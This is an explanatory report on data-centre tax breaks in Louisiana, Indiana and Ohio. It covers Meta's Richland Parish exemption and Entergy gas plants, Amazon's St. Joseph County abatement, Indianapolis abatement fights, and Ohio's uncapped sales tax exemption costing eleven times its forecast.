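| Land | Long-term lease of the state's site |
| Training | $250,000 from the state's community college system for courses at a local college |
| Industrial Tax Exemption | Property tax relief for Entergy's power plants, not for Meta itself |

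The jobs that count towards the second-phase PILOT must pay at least 150 percent of the state's average salary, or roughly $93,000. The first phase has its own PILOT with job requirements, and the state can reclaim the land if Meta fails to invest enough.

State officials have not put a value on the sales tax exemption. Good Jobs First found that Louisiana is one of 14 states that do not disclose what their data-centre tax breaks cost.

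### What the $3.3 billion estimate counts

The most widely quoted figure, $3.3 billion, comes from the news site Sherwood News. Angelo (2026), in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion*, gives the two inputs, which are about $35 billion of AI chips and a combined state and local sales tax rate of 9.56 percent:

$35 billion × 0.0956 = $3.35 billion

This figure covers only one purchase of chips, though news reports often mention it alongside the exemption's 20-year term. If Meta replaced the chips every five years at the same price, it would buy four sets in 20 years and save $13.4 billion. If it replaced them every three years, it would buy seven sets and save $23.4 billion. These totals are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows what Meta will buy in the 2040s. The original estimate also leaves out chillers, other equipment and the property tax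 relief. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First calls it conservative.

The chips alone would cost three and a half times the $10 billion that Meta first announced, so the $10 billion cannot have included them. Saying that Louisiana is paying a third of the project's cost is therefore misleading.

Lake reports that Meta still pays a 1 percent local sales tax on its purchases, but also describes the equipment as exempt from local tax. If the 1 percent tax applies to the chips, the estimated saving on the first set falls to $3.0 billion. If Meta would otherwise have built in Texas, Louisiana would not have collected the revenue even without the tax break.

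### The cost per job

Meta originally projected 500 jobs at the finished site, so $3.35 billion comes to $6.7 million per job, or $335,000 per job each year for 20 years. That annual figure is more than three times the minimum salary in the second-phase PILOT. Meta now projects 1,000 jobs by 2036, but the second phase will also add tax-free equipment, so the amount per job won't fall by half.

The ratio excludes construction workers, whose number Meta first expected to peak at 5,000 and now expects to peak at 7,500. It also excludes the 1,000 indirect jobs that the state predicted from the first phase, which would lower the cost to $2.2 million per job. The taxes that Meta does pay aren't counted either. The ratio also leaves out the tax saved on replacement chips, which would raise the cost, and it doesn't show how many of the jobs will go to parish residents.

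Data centres buy a lot of equipment and employ few people, so a tax break that grows with equipment purchases will always look expensive per job. The high cost per job is good evidence that the exemption is a poor way to create jobs, but it doesn't show whether the state and parish will end up with more money. That depends on the taxes they collect, the services they have to provide and whether Meta would have come anyway.

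The job figures are also Meta's own. The company calls the jobs "operational" and had not guaranteed they would be permanent when *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025) reported on the vote. In 2026 a judge at the state's utility regulator ordered Meta to provide evidence for its projections of jobs and power demand. Meta argued that the regulator didn't need the evidence, and the commissioners overturned the order by 3 votes to 1, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026).

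### The gas plants and what Meta pays for them

Entergy plans to build ten gas-fired power plants to supply the campus. It will own them and connect them to the general grid. The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, approved the first three in August 2025 and is due to vote on the other seven on December 16, 2026.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3 | 7 |
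| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
| Original cost estimate for the plants | $3.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Meta affiliate | Laidley | Evest |
| Length of power contract | 15 years | 20 years |
| Time over which plants operate or are paid off | About 30 years of operation | 20 years to pay off four plants, 32 for the other three |

On these estimates, the second set costs 73 percent more per megawatt than the first.

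Each year, a regulated utility charges customers for part of a power plant's construction cost, a return to investors on the unpaid balance, and the plant's operating costs. Meta will cover this full charge for the first three plants for 15 years, according to Data Center Dynamics. If Entergy recovers the construction cost evenly over 30 years, half of the $3.2 billion will still be unpaid when the contract ends. Unless Meta renews, Entergy's other customers will owe the remaining $1.6 billion. They would get the plants' electricity in return, which could be a reasonable bargain if they need it by then.

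The second contract sets Evest minimum charges that cover construction costs, investors' returns, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. But the contract will start in 2028, before Entergy finishes all the plants, and three of the plants will take 32 years to pay off. Entergy expects customers to have paid about 75 percent of the cost of the plants and batteries by the time the contract ends. Arbaje (2026), in the Union of Concerned Scientists critique *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks*, estimates that the remaining cost will be $3.4 billion.

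The minimum charges do not cover fuel, pipeline capacity or major maintenance. Major maintenance alone costs about $10.3 million a year at each plant. Entergy spreads these costs across all its customers, including Meta. If Meta uses less electricity than it forecast, it will pay less towards them, but Entergy will still have to pay for the pipeline capacity it reserved.

Who pays for power lines is also in dispute. Entergy says Meta is paying for 240 miles of new lines in the expansion. But Earthjustice's *Louisiana Regulators Asked to Investigate Shady Meta Financing Deal* says all customers will pay more than $500 million for lines that only the first phase needs. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, represents the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, in the case.

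### Who pays if Meta leaves early

Meta now owns 20 percent of the original project, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the other 80 percent. The consumer groups say this arrangement lets Meta leave after four years. They also doubt that Meta still guarantees Laidley's payments, because Laidley now belongs to a new holding company with no assets of its own. Meta registered that company on August 20, 2025, the day the commission approved the first three plants. The groups asked for an investigation in January 2026, and the commission declined in February.

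If Meta ended the second contract early, Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge its other customers for whatever remained unpaid. Entergy's shareholders would still earn a return of about 9.7 percent, so the utility would have good reason to do so even if selling the plants or pursuing Meta for the money would be better for customers.

Entergy argues that other customers will come out ahead. It projects $30.4 billion in revenue from the second phase over 20 years against $28.5 billion in costs, a gain of $1.9 billion. If Meta doesn't renew after 20 years, the gain falls to $991 million, or about 3.5 percent of the costs. (Entergy also advertises a figure of $2.65 billion, which probably includes the $650 million it had already claimed for the first phase.)

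A margin of 3.5 percent is thin for a 20-year forecast. By May 2026, the projected capital cost of the first phase had risen from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion. Meta's minimum charges might cover that overrun, so the greater risks are probably fuel prices and how much power Meta uses. According to Arbaje, Entergy took Meta's demand figure and didn't test a lower one.

### Why the regulator approved the first plants

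The commission voted 4 to 1 for approval in August 2025. Foster Campbell, who proposed it, called the project a chance to bring jobs to one of the poorest regions in Louisiana. He also cited the conditions protecting other customers and the range of groups that had accepted the settlement, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Those groups included the commission's staff, Walmart and the Sierra Club, an environmental group that now opposes the seven additional plants.

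Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, told the meeting that Meta would cover the full cost of the three plants. Sisung thought it possible but unlikely that other customers would have to pay for them after 15 years. Davante Lewis, the dissenting commissioner, thought the settlement was rushed. The commission had planned to vote in October, after a judge's recommendation, but brought the vote forward. Entergy had warned that delays might send Meta to another state, according to Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. Meta had been due to start work on the site eight months earlier, so the warning was less persuasive than it would have been in 2024.

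Logan Burke, who runs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, objected that the protections might not last. Entergy claims the right to change its contract with Meta without the commission's permission, as long as it gives notice. Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, replied that during the contract Meta pays the full cost of the infrastructure it needs, and that its contributions to Entergy's general costs keep other customers' bills down. Meta also said that other customers "aren't paying our costs", in a statement quoted by The Lens (2026), a New Orleans news site.

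The commission agreed in April 2026 to fast-track the seven additional plants, again by 4 votes to 1. Under this procedure, Entergy doesn't have to show that its plan is the cheapest way to supply Meta. Three groups have asked a court to stop the December vote, arguing that the commission adopted the procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). In August, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) had reported that an Entergy vice-president twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions on projects for Meta and Hyundai.

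### The Texas power plant

The contracts cover plants that Entergy builds for Meta, but a customer this large can also create costs elsewhere on the grid. In 2026 Entergy proposed buying Cottonwood, an existing 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas, to avoid a power shortage. May said that no single customer was driving the purchase and that Entergy had forecast a shortage before Meta arrived. Sisung agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power, but testified that the immediate shortage came mainly from how much power Meta wanted and how soon.

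*Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that Entergy filed a settlement on December 4 in which Meta agreed to pay $331 million. Laidley would put $238 million towards a different Entergy plant, reducing what other customers owe for it. Cottonwood's seller would cut its price by $100 million and recover $93 million of that by charging more for equipment for the second phase. Evest would pay for that equipment through its electricity bills.

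A typical household would pay $3.60 a month for Cottonwood in the first year, compared with $7.27 under Entergy's original plan. Sisung estimates the monthly charge will fall to 84 cents once the other plant opens, which Entergy expects in October 2030. Commissioners are due to vote on the purchase on December 16 as well.

Sisung's testimony is important because Sisung was on the commission's own side and had supported the first deal. The testimony is hard to reconcile with the promise that Meta's arrival would cost other customers nothing. The settlement would make Meta pay for much of the problem, but only after months of dispute.

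Landry ordered state officials in June to develop protections for other customers. Since October, companies that want the sales tax exemption have had to submit written commitments on matters including power costs and local taxes. Burke says the state has no clear legal way to enforce these commitments except through the tax break. Louisiana has mostly negotiated with one customer at a time, whereas Ohio's largest utility has a tariff for all new data centres.

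### What the parish has received

Meta pays "tens of millions of dollars" a year in taxes that support local services, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. A local ordinance directs the 1 percent sales tax on Meta's purchases into bonuses for school employees. The bonuses reached about $50,000 for some teachers, in a state where the average teacher's salary is $56,785. Other school staff received $17,000.

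A director of the parish chamber of commerce told The Wall Street Journal that sales tax revenue at this level "may be somewhat temporary". When construction spending ends, the parish will depend more on property tax, which the PILOT can cut by 80 percent for the second phase. Loudoun County, by contrast, taxes servers every year and collects more each time their owners replace them.

Meta has also increased its pledge for roads, water and sewers from $200 million to $1 billion. It has awarded more than $1.6 billion in contracts to Louisiana companies. One bus company, Mayo Tours, expanded from 40 coaches to 102. Most of its drivers at the site now earn more than $80,000, in a region where the median income is $42,000.

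Thousands of construction workers have brought heavier traffic and higher rents, and some landlords have tried to evict tenants. Erika James, who grew up in Richland Parish and now lives in a mobile home park about 30 minutes from the site, told Fortune that local families couldn't find housing unless they could pay "triple prices". James, who has two children, was considering leaving the area.

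## Why an Indiana county came to regret Amazon's tax abatement

Indiana had exempted data centres from sales tax since 2019, so Amazon did not need a new law to build there, whereas Meta had needed one in Louisiana. Amazon also wanted relief from local property tax. In August 2024 St. Joseph County, which includes South Bend, waived most of the property tax on a campus Amazon was building near New Carlisle. By March 2026, four of the nine county council members were asking Amazon to renegotiate.

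Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, had announced the campus in April 2024. The state's development agency, IEDC (2024), said AWS planned to invest $11 billion and create at least 1,000 jobs, and called the project the largest planned capital investment in Indiana's history. Amazon uses the site for Project Rainier, an AI computing cluster that will draw up to 2.2 gigawatts when complete, according to The Indiana Citizen.

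### What the county waived

| Property | Share of tax waived | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings | 50 percent | 10 years |
| Servers and other data-centre equipment | 85 percent | 35 years |
| Eight support buildings | None | |

The tax break on buildings covered 16 data-centre shells of about 200,000 square feet each, according to Inside Indiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. The council gave it a 50-year window because construction could take 20 to 30 years, ABC57 reported in *County Council advances tax abatements for Amazon Data Center*.

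The equipment exemption is almost certainly worth much more, because it also covers replacement servers. If Amazon replaces them every five years, the exemption will cover seven sets. St. Joseph County gave up 85 percent of the kind of tax that Loudoun County relies on.

Bill Schalliol, the county's economic development director, estimated that Amazon would save a net $1.9 billion and still pay more than $722 million in tax over 35 years, or about $20.6 million a year. That is consistent with county commissioner Carl Baxmeyer's claim that Amazon would become the largest taxpayer and pay more than $20 million a year. Baxmeyer said this was a little under a quarter of the county's annual budget, according to Data Center Dynamics. His comparison overstates the gain to the county's budget, because Indiana counties share property tax with school districts, townships and libraries.

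Amazon also signed a community enhancement agreement, which Schalliol valued at $143 million, to support parks, schools, fire departments, roads and utilities. Indiana Michigan Power, the local electric utility, told the council that other customers would not pay for the extra power.

The first large tax bills arrived in 2026. *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (Gerber, 2026) reports that the abatements cost the county $38 million in property tax in the first half of the year. WVPE's *Council Republicans ask Amazon to give back some data center tax break* (2026) reports that Amy Drake, a Republican council member, said Amazon would pay about $12.6 million in its first year and save more than $50 million. On Drake's figures, Amazon pays about a fifth of what it would otherwise owe. The two figures for the saving probably come from different estimates, since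 $38 million for half a year would be $76 million for a full year if the second half matched the first.

Council members now put the total at $4 billion over 35 years, according to WVPE's *Amazon declines publicly discussing renegotiating tax break* (2026). That is more than twice Schalliol's figure and averages $114 million a year, so they must be assuming that the campus will keep growing. This is plausible, as Amazon now plans 30 data centres there instead of 16. The gap may also exist partly because Schalliol's net figure subtracted some of what Amazon agreed to pay.

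### Whether Amazon would have left

Randy Figg, a Republican council member, voted for the package and now regrets it. He told Gerber that development officials had indicated in 2024 that AWS would walk away without the tax breaks, but he now thinks it probably would not have. "I'm done with taxpayers supporting these businesses," he said.

Drake had said much the same before the council approved the package 7 to 2. She told members that the project "would happen most likely anyway", and pointed out that Amazon had already obtained eight building permits and started building. The construction shows that Amazon wanted the site, but it doesn't prove that the company would have accepted any terms. Schalliol had said publicly in April that more local tax breaks were coming, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces*,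 so Amazon may have started building because it expected the council to agree. By August, though, Amazon would have lost money and time by leaving, and the council could probably have pushed for better terms with little risk.

The county's other advantages included a large aquifer beneath the site, proximity to Chicago, and a major fibre-optic route along the nearby toll road (Parrott, 2026). Amazon had also secured a 50-year sales tax exemption from the state, according to the state's announcement, carried by Giant FM.

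Schalliol disagreed about how much the local break mattered. He said the equipment exemption was what really sold Amazon on the location, according to ABC57's *St. Joseph County Council voting for Amazon tax abatements*. A saving of $1.9 billion on an $11 billion project, even spread over 35 years, could well determine which of two similar sites a company chooses. But Schalliol had negotiated the deal, so he had reason to think it necessary, and a company offered such a saving has no reason to admit it would have come for less.

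Bryan Tanner, the council's Democratic president, still defends the deal. He doesn't think Amazon would have invested as much without it, and says the company now projects more than 3,000 permanent jobs. That is three times the number announced in 2024, when Schalliol expected Amazon to employ 400 people and contractors to employ hundreds more. Tanner's claim that the deal led to a larger campus is harder to dismiss than the threat to leave, because Amazon might have built its first few buildings at New Carlisle anyway and put later ones somewhere cheaper.

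Microsoft, the closest comparison, is building a data centre at Granger, in the same county, and has not asked for a property tax break. Dan Schaetzle, a council member, sent it a list of 18 requests worth more than $43 million, including $10 million to pay off a bond for the county's parks, according to WVPE's *County still asking Microsoft for utility help despite no tax break* (2026). Microsoft's project shows that a hyperscale company will build in St. Joseph County at the full tax rate in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2024, which Drake herself called a different world, because companies then still expected abatements and fewer counties were turning them away.

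In March 2026 Drake, Figg and two other Republicans wrote to Amazon asking it to renegotiate. Amazon did not respond publicly. WVPE (2026) reported that they wrote again in June, asking it to pay voluntarily into a fund that would reduce homeowners' tax bills. Drake suggested $7 million, or about $100 for each of the county's 71,000 homeowners. In August she said Amazon officials had told members privately that they weren't interested in revisiting the issue. Tanner dismissed the campaign as "a political tactic leading into an election".

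The technology industry's public defence came from the trade group NetChoice. Its *Indiana’s Data Center Boom and the “Subsidy” Myth* describes the county's package as a 10-year, 50 percent abatement, "well short of a full exemption", and says the county now collects new revenue from land that used to sit vacant. The new revenue is real, but the description leaves out the 85 percent exemption for equipment, the larger part of the deal.

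### What a new taxpayer adds to an Indiana budget

Figg asked Gerber to imagine what the county could have done with the $38 million. In Indiana, however, much of that money would have lowered other taxpayers' bills.

Indiana law limits the total property tax, or levy, that each local government may raise in a year. The limit grows by a percentage based on the growth of personal income in the state, regardless of what companies build locally. A government sets its tax rate by dividing its levy by the assessed value of all taxable property, so a large new taxpayer lowers the rate.

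Suppose a county is allowed to raise $100 million and has $10 billion of taxable property. A company then builds a campus assessed at $2.5 billion.

| | No campus | Campus pays full tax | Campus is 85 percent exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable value | $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $10.375 billion |
| Tax rate | 1.00 percent | 0.80 percent | 0.96 percent |
| Paid by the campus | | $20 million | $3.6 million |
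| Paid by everyone else | $100 million | $80 million | $96.4 million |
| Total collected | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The exemption costs the county's other taxpayers $16.4 million but does not reduce the county budget. The usual calculation of forgone revenue, which applies the 0.96 percent rate to the exempt property, would overstate the loss at $20.5 million because the rate would have been lower if the campus had paid in full.

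A large new taxpayer does bring local governments some revenue where tax rates are high. Indiana's constitution caps each owner's property tax bill, at 1 percent of value for an owner-occupied home, as Reedy explained in *Senate Enrolled Act 1 Memorandum* (2025), a briefing for the city of Bloomington. When the rate would push a bill above the cap, the local government loses the difference. A large new taxpayer lowers the rate, so fewer bills reach the cap and the government collects more of its permitted levy.

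Negotiated payments can also fall outside the levy limit, so the county can spend money from a development agreement, such as Amazon's $143 million, on top of its ordinary property tax revenue. This makes trading some tax for such a payment more sensible than it looks for officials planning a budget. Homeowners see little of the benefit, and Drake proposed a $100 credit to give them some of it.

Senate Enrolled Act 1, which Governor Mike Braun signed in April 2025, made the trade look much worse by cutting property taxes across Indiana. Gerber cites an estimate by the legislature's staff that the law will cost cities and counties more than $1.4 billion by the end of 2028, including a projected $100 million in St. Joseph County. 95.3 MNC's *Open letter urges support for St. Joseph County data centers* reports a local resident's higher estimate for the county, $90 million a year from 2027.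 Figg says these losses are a major reason for his regret.

The law also raised the exemption for business equipment from $80,000 to $2 million of assessed value. In *Assessor says state property tax changes threaten public services without development* (Parrott, 2025), county assessor Mike Castellon said this would remove nearly 9,600 of about 10,000 business filings from the tax roll. The exemption makes almost no difference to Amazon, whose equipment is worth billions. But it leaves the county relying on a few hundred large owners for its equipment tax, and the county had already agreed not to tax 85 percent of the equipment that Amazon, the largest of them, brings to New Carlisle.

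Castellon was speaking in December 2025, just after the council refused to rezone land for another data centre, worth $13 billion. He warned that without more development, the county would have to cut services or raise property or income taxes. The council voted 6 to 3 in September 2026 to begin zoning changes that would ban new hyperscale data centres, according to ABC57's *Economic impact shapes opposition to St. Joseph County data center ban*.

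### What the state gives up

Indiana has no local sales tax, so the state alone bears the cost of exempting data centres from its 7 percent tax on equipment and electricity. That cost had reached $655 million as of 2025, and Amazon received most of that year's benefit. A state study released on December 1, 2026 put the total since 2019 at $825 million (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026, *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks*). That is the tax on nearly $12 billion of purchases.

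Indianapolis Business Journal's *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026) reports that the Indiana Finance Authority wrote the 102-page study with the state's development agency. Officials still can't say definitively whether the industry brings the state more money than it costs. The Data Center Coalition cites a study it commissioned, which found that data centre growth in Indiana generated more than $327 million in state and local taxes in 2023.

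Legislators tried in early 2026 to give localities a share of the state's savings for data centres. The Senate voted that a new data centre should pay its local government at least 1 percent of its electricity and equipment costs. Three days later, after private meetings with industry lobbyists, legislators dropped equipment and changed the payment to at most 1 percent of the sales tax saved on electricity, as Davies (2026), in *That 1% incentive to encourage data center approvals*, describes. For a data centre with a $500 million annual electricity bill:

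- The Senate's version required at least 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million a year, plus the payment on equipment.
- The final law allows at most 1 percent of the $35 million of sales tax saved, or $350,000 a year.

The payment applies only to data centres that win local approval after June 30, 2026, so the existing New Carlisle campus does not have to pay it. Ed Soliday, who sponsored the original exemption, thought the Senate's version was too generous to localities. Craig Snow, the bill's lead sponsor, conceded that the final amount was "really just not a lot".

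### How other Indiana governments changed course

By October 2026, 36 of Indiana's 92 counties had banned data centres or imposed moratoriums on them. Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that many local officials had not understood their bargaining power when the first projects arrived. Because the restrictions leave fewer sites available and demand for AI is growing, officials in places that still want a data centre can now refuse an abatement and also ask developers for more.

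In October, Kokomo, a city north of Indianapolis, told Digital Realty, a colocation company, that it would get no local abatement for a 476-acre campus, and the company accepted. Mayor Tyler Moore said the city had "rolled the dice". The city expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the campus is complete in 2033. The result is encouraging for other cities, although Digital Realty has not built anything yet and the revenue is a forecast.

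Governor Braun took a similar position on November 16, saying that he still supported data centres but that they should not receive local tax abatements. "These are the richest companies in the world," he said. Refusing local abatements costs the state nothing, and Braun did not propose changing the state's own sales tax exemption. The governors or governors-elect of all four neighbouring states and Wisconsin have paused their exemptions or supported cutting them back, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?*.

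Indiana's politicians remain divided on abatements. In October the legislature's fiscal analysts questioned whether abatements work, and some Republican lawmakers disputed the findings (Thorp, 2026, *Report finds tax abatements may not be effective. Republicans aren't so sure*). Early that year, the council in Hobart, near Chicago, unanimously approved an abatement for another Amazon campus after 90 minutes of mostly hostile public comment (ABC57, *Hobart Common Council approves property tax abatement for 500-acre Amazon data center*).

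### The Indianapolis decisions

Indianapolis approved one large abatement in September 2026 and by November was preparing to reject another. On September 16 the Metropolitan Development Commission, an appointed body for planning and tax abatements, granted Sabey Data Centers an abatement of more than $240 million for a $4.3 billion project (Cassel 2026, *City approves $240 million tax break*).

DC Blox, a developer from Georgia, wanted a tax break of about $113 million for two buildings near the Irvington neighbourhood on the east side. The commission had approved the campus itself by 6 votes to 1 in July, over the objections of dozens of protesters (Anderson, 2026, *East side data center wins approval, despite community opposition*). But both the commission and the City-County Council had to approve the tax break, and on November 9 a council committee recommended refusing it (Weddle, 2026,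 *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center*).

The full council never voted because DC Blox withdrew its request on December 2, five days before the scheduled vote (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican councillor who supported the project, said there was "no path forward on votes".

| Developer | Investment | Tax break | Outcome by early December |
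|---|---|---|---|
| Sabey | $4.3 billion | More than $240 million | Approved |
| DC Blox | $1.8 billion to $2 billion | $113 million | Withdrawn before the council vote |
| Metrobloks | | $183 million | Pending |

DC Blox requested a tax abatement worth about 6 percent of its planned investment, much the same as Sabey's. The company told residents in *Tax Abatements & Our Data Centers* (2026) that it wanted terms consistent with other projects in the city and state. Its complaint about consistency was fair, but elected councillors had to vote on its request, whereas an appointed commission had approved Sabey's two months earlier.

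Most of the tax savings would have gone to the companies renting space in the buildings. By Fenwick's breakdown, DC Blox would have saved $8.9 million on buildings and $11.6 million on equipment, and its future tenants would have saved $92.5 million. DC Blox offered about $28.5 million for a community plan, $8 million more than it would have saved directly. It must have expected the tenants' lower taxes to help it fill the buildings or charge higher rents.

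DC Blox says it will continue "working with the community" but has not said whether it will build without the tax break. Its decision will be better evidence of whether abatements are necessary than what Figg or Schalliol say about 2024.

Metrobloks, another developer, is still seeking a $183 million abatement for a data centre in the Martindale Brightwood neighbourhood. It has offered the area $22.5 million if the tax break passes (Benson, *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers*, 2026). Its request needs only four votes from the appointed commission (Focal News, *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight*, 2026).

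## Why Ohio paused a tax exemption that cost eleven times its forecast

In 2025, Ohio waived about eleven times the $136 million in data-centre sales tax that its tax department had forecast. That was nearly twice the $825 million that neighbouring Indiana waived over seven years. The cost became public in May 2026, and within days Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, stopped the state from granting new exemptions. Companies that already had one kept it.

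### How the exemption works

Ohio created its exemption in 2013, and a state board, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, decides on each application. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 122.175* (2025), a data centre needs at least $100 million of investment within three years and, from the third year of the agreement, an annual payroll of at least $1.5 million, enough to pay 20 people $75,000 each. The board must also find that the exemption is "a major factor" in the company's decision to build. It can then waive all or part of the tax for as long as it chooses.

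The exemption covers servers, cooling systems and construction materials. It can even cover a private gas-fired power plant, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*, a Signal Ohio story distributed by the Associated Press. Companies save the state's 5.75 percent sales tax as well as county and transit taxes.

Mihalik (2026), the director of Ohio's Department of Development, told legislators that 18 companies had exemption agreements. Early agreements often waived all of the tax for up to 40 years, while recent ones generally waived half for 10 to 15 years. The state set no limit on how much a company could buy tax-free.

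### The forecast and the result

In November 2024 the Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report* forecast that the exemption would cost $130.4 million in fiscal 2024, rising by about 4 percent a year to $148 million in fiscal 2027. The department later released the actual costs:

| Year | Forecast, state tax | Actual, state tax | Actual, local tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $130.4 million | $554.9 million | $166.8 million |
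| 2025 | $135.8 million | $1,568.7 million | $446.3 million |

The forecasts are for fiscal years, which end in June, while the actual costs are for calendar years, according to the Ohio Senate's *Smith calls for immediate termination of data center tax break*. This makes little difference to the comparison, because the actual cost in calendar 2025 was still 11 times the $138.8 million average of the forecasts for fiscal 2025 and 2026.

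DeWine's office reported that companies with exemptions had made $27.2 billion of capital investment in 2025 (Office of Ohio Governor Mike DeWine (2026)). Applying the state tax rate to that sum gives almost exactly the published cost:

$27.2 billion × 0.0575 = $1.56 billion

Officials probably calculated the investment from the tax, or the tax from the investment, so the match isn't independent evidence of the cost. It is closer than expected, because some companies still pay part of the tax, which should put the waived amount below 5.75 percent of what they spent, and because capital investment normally includes land, which carries no sales tax. Shortly before the governor's statement, News 5 Cleveland's *Calls for change as Ohio sales-tax break for data centers* had arrived at the same $27.2 billion by dividing the waived tax by 5.75 percent. DeWine also put investment for 2024 and 2025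 together at roughly $37 billion, and dividing the two years' waived tax by 5.75 percent gives $36.9 billion.

### Why the forecast failed

The state based its forecast on past claims, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026). But those claims had grown much faster than 4 percent a year, rising from $4.4 million in 2016 to $554.9 million in 2024, an average of 83 percent a year. Another year of growth at that rate would have taken the cost to about $1 billion in 2025, a third below the actual cost but far closer to it than the $136 million forecast.

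Andrea Lannom, a spokeswoman for the tax department, said it had used the best data and growth forecasts available at the time. That is hard to accept in full, because when the department published its forecast, the cost that year was already four times as high, and companies with exemptions must file returns showing the tax they would otherwise have owed. The department also said it couldn't release figures from before 2024 because fewer than ten companies had claimed the exemption. Confidentiality explains why legislators didn't see the growth coming, but the department's analysts had access to the returns.

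The exemption had no cap, so its cost could exceed the forecast. The Department of Development valued all 18 companies' exemptions at $2.3 billion in total, including $600 million each for Google, Meta and Amazon over 40-year terms, according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio committed at least 2.3 billion dollars in sales tax breaks*. The department based that total on the investments companies had first planned, and warned that final costs could be "significantly higher" because the exemption was uncapped. The state waived $2.1 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone.

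Those plans date from when data centres were smaller and companies spent much less on servers. The amount of state tax waived nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025 as companies equipped buildings for AI. The longest exemptions also cover replacement servers for decades.

Georgia and Texas made similar mistakes, as did Virginia when it renewed its exemption in 2016. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) compares earlier and later figures for Georgia and Texas.

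| State | Period | Earlier forecast | Later figure | Later figure ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2025 | $135.8 million | $1.57 billion | 11.6 |
| Texas | 2025 | $130 million | More than $1 billion | 7.8 |
| Georgia | Fiscal 2026 | $327 million | $2.5 billion | 7.6 |

Georgia raised its estimate only eight months after publishing the first one. Its new figure is still a forecast and includes local tax, which Ohio's figure leaves out. Texas made its forecast in 2023, two years ahead. All three states wrote their exemptions before the AI boom and let the cost rise with companies' purchases.

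Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the exemption for large projects, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, saying an abrupt change could undermine investment. The exemption now runs to the end of 2031.

### The veto and the pause

Ohio's Republican-controlled legislature voted to close the exemption to new applicants in 2025, when it still believed the exemption cost little. Signal Ohio's *Ohio Senate budget would end a huge tax break for big tech* put the expected loss that year at $127 million. The budget would have barred the Tax Credit Authority from signing new agreements from October 1, 2025. Legislators wanted the money to help pay for income tax cuts. The legislative budget office's *Greenbook* (Ridzwan, 2025) estimated that those cuts would cost $529 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.15 billion in fiscal 2027.

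Governor DeWine vetoed the repeal, arguing that Ohio was competing with other states for technology jobs and that data centres had brought billions of dollars of construction work. He also said they strengthened the tax base of local schools, according to WLIO, a television station in Lima.

House Speaker Matt Huffman, a fellow Republican, spent the next year trying to gather the 60 votes needed to override the veto. Policy Matters Ohio's *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (2026) supported an override but noted that existing agreements would continue, so the state would not recover the money it was already losing.

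News 5 Cleveland first reported that the exemption's cost in 2024 had far exceeded the forecast. In May 2026 Signal Ohio and the AP published the much larger figure for 2025. David Thomas, a Republican representative, said legislators had learned of the increase only from the news. On May 27 Governor DeWine told the Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new applications while a joint legislative committee studied the industry. He still defended data centres as "a critical component" of the economy.

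The pause had one exception, an application already under way. On June 1 the authority approved a $42.3 million exemption for Cologix, a colocation company that had promised to invest $1.17 billion and hire 90 people, according to Signal Akron's *Ohio approves last data center exemption before moratorium*. The exemption amounts to $470,000 per job. An official from a local development group told the authority that the company had considered Minnesota, Iowa and Canada, and that the tax break was a "highly critical factor" in its choice of Ohio. At least in this case, the "major factor" test therefore relied on a project supporter's account of the company's alternatives.

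Legislators tried to pass a broader bill before their summer recess. It would have capped local property tax abatements at 50 percent, regulated water use and created a separate electricity rate class for data centres. Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026) reports that it would also have cut the sales tax exemption for new projects. A senator negotiating the bill said it would essentially halve the exemption, with better terms for companies that built their own power plants or used former industrial land.

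Senate leaders pulled the vote on the bill late on the last scheduled night because House Republicans wanted to abolish the exemption, according to Signal Akron's *Ohio Republicans back off effort to kill a beefy tax credit*. The bill might have changed little for new applicants, since Mihalik had testified that recent agreements generally waived only half the tax already. Its failure left the pause in place, so new applicants get no exemption. News reports nevertheless treated the outcome as a victory for the technology companies.

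DeWine said in August that the pause would last until he left office in January 2027 and that the next governor should decide what followed, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the November election, wants to stop construction of new data centres unless they cover their own costs, hire union labour and use former industrial land instead of farmland. She needs the legislature's help for much of this.

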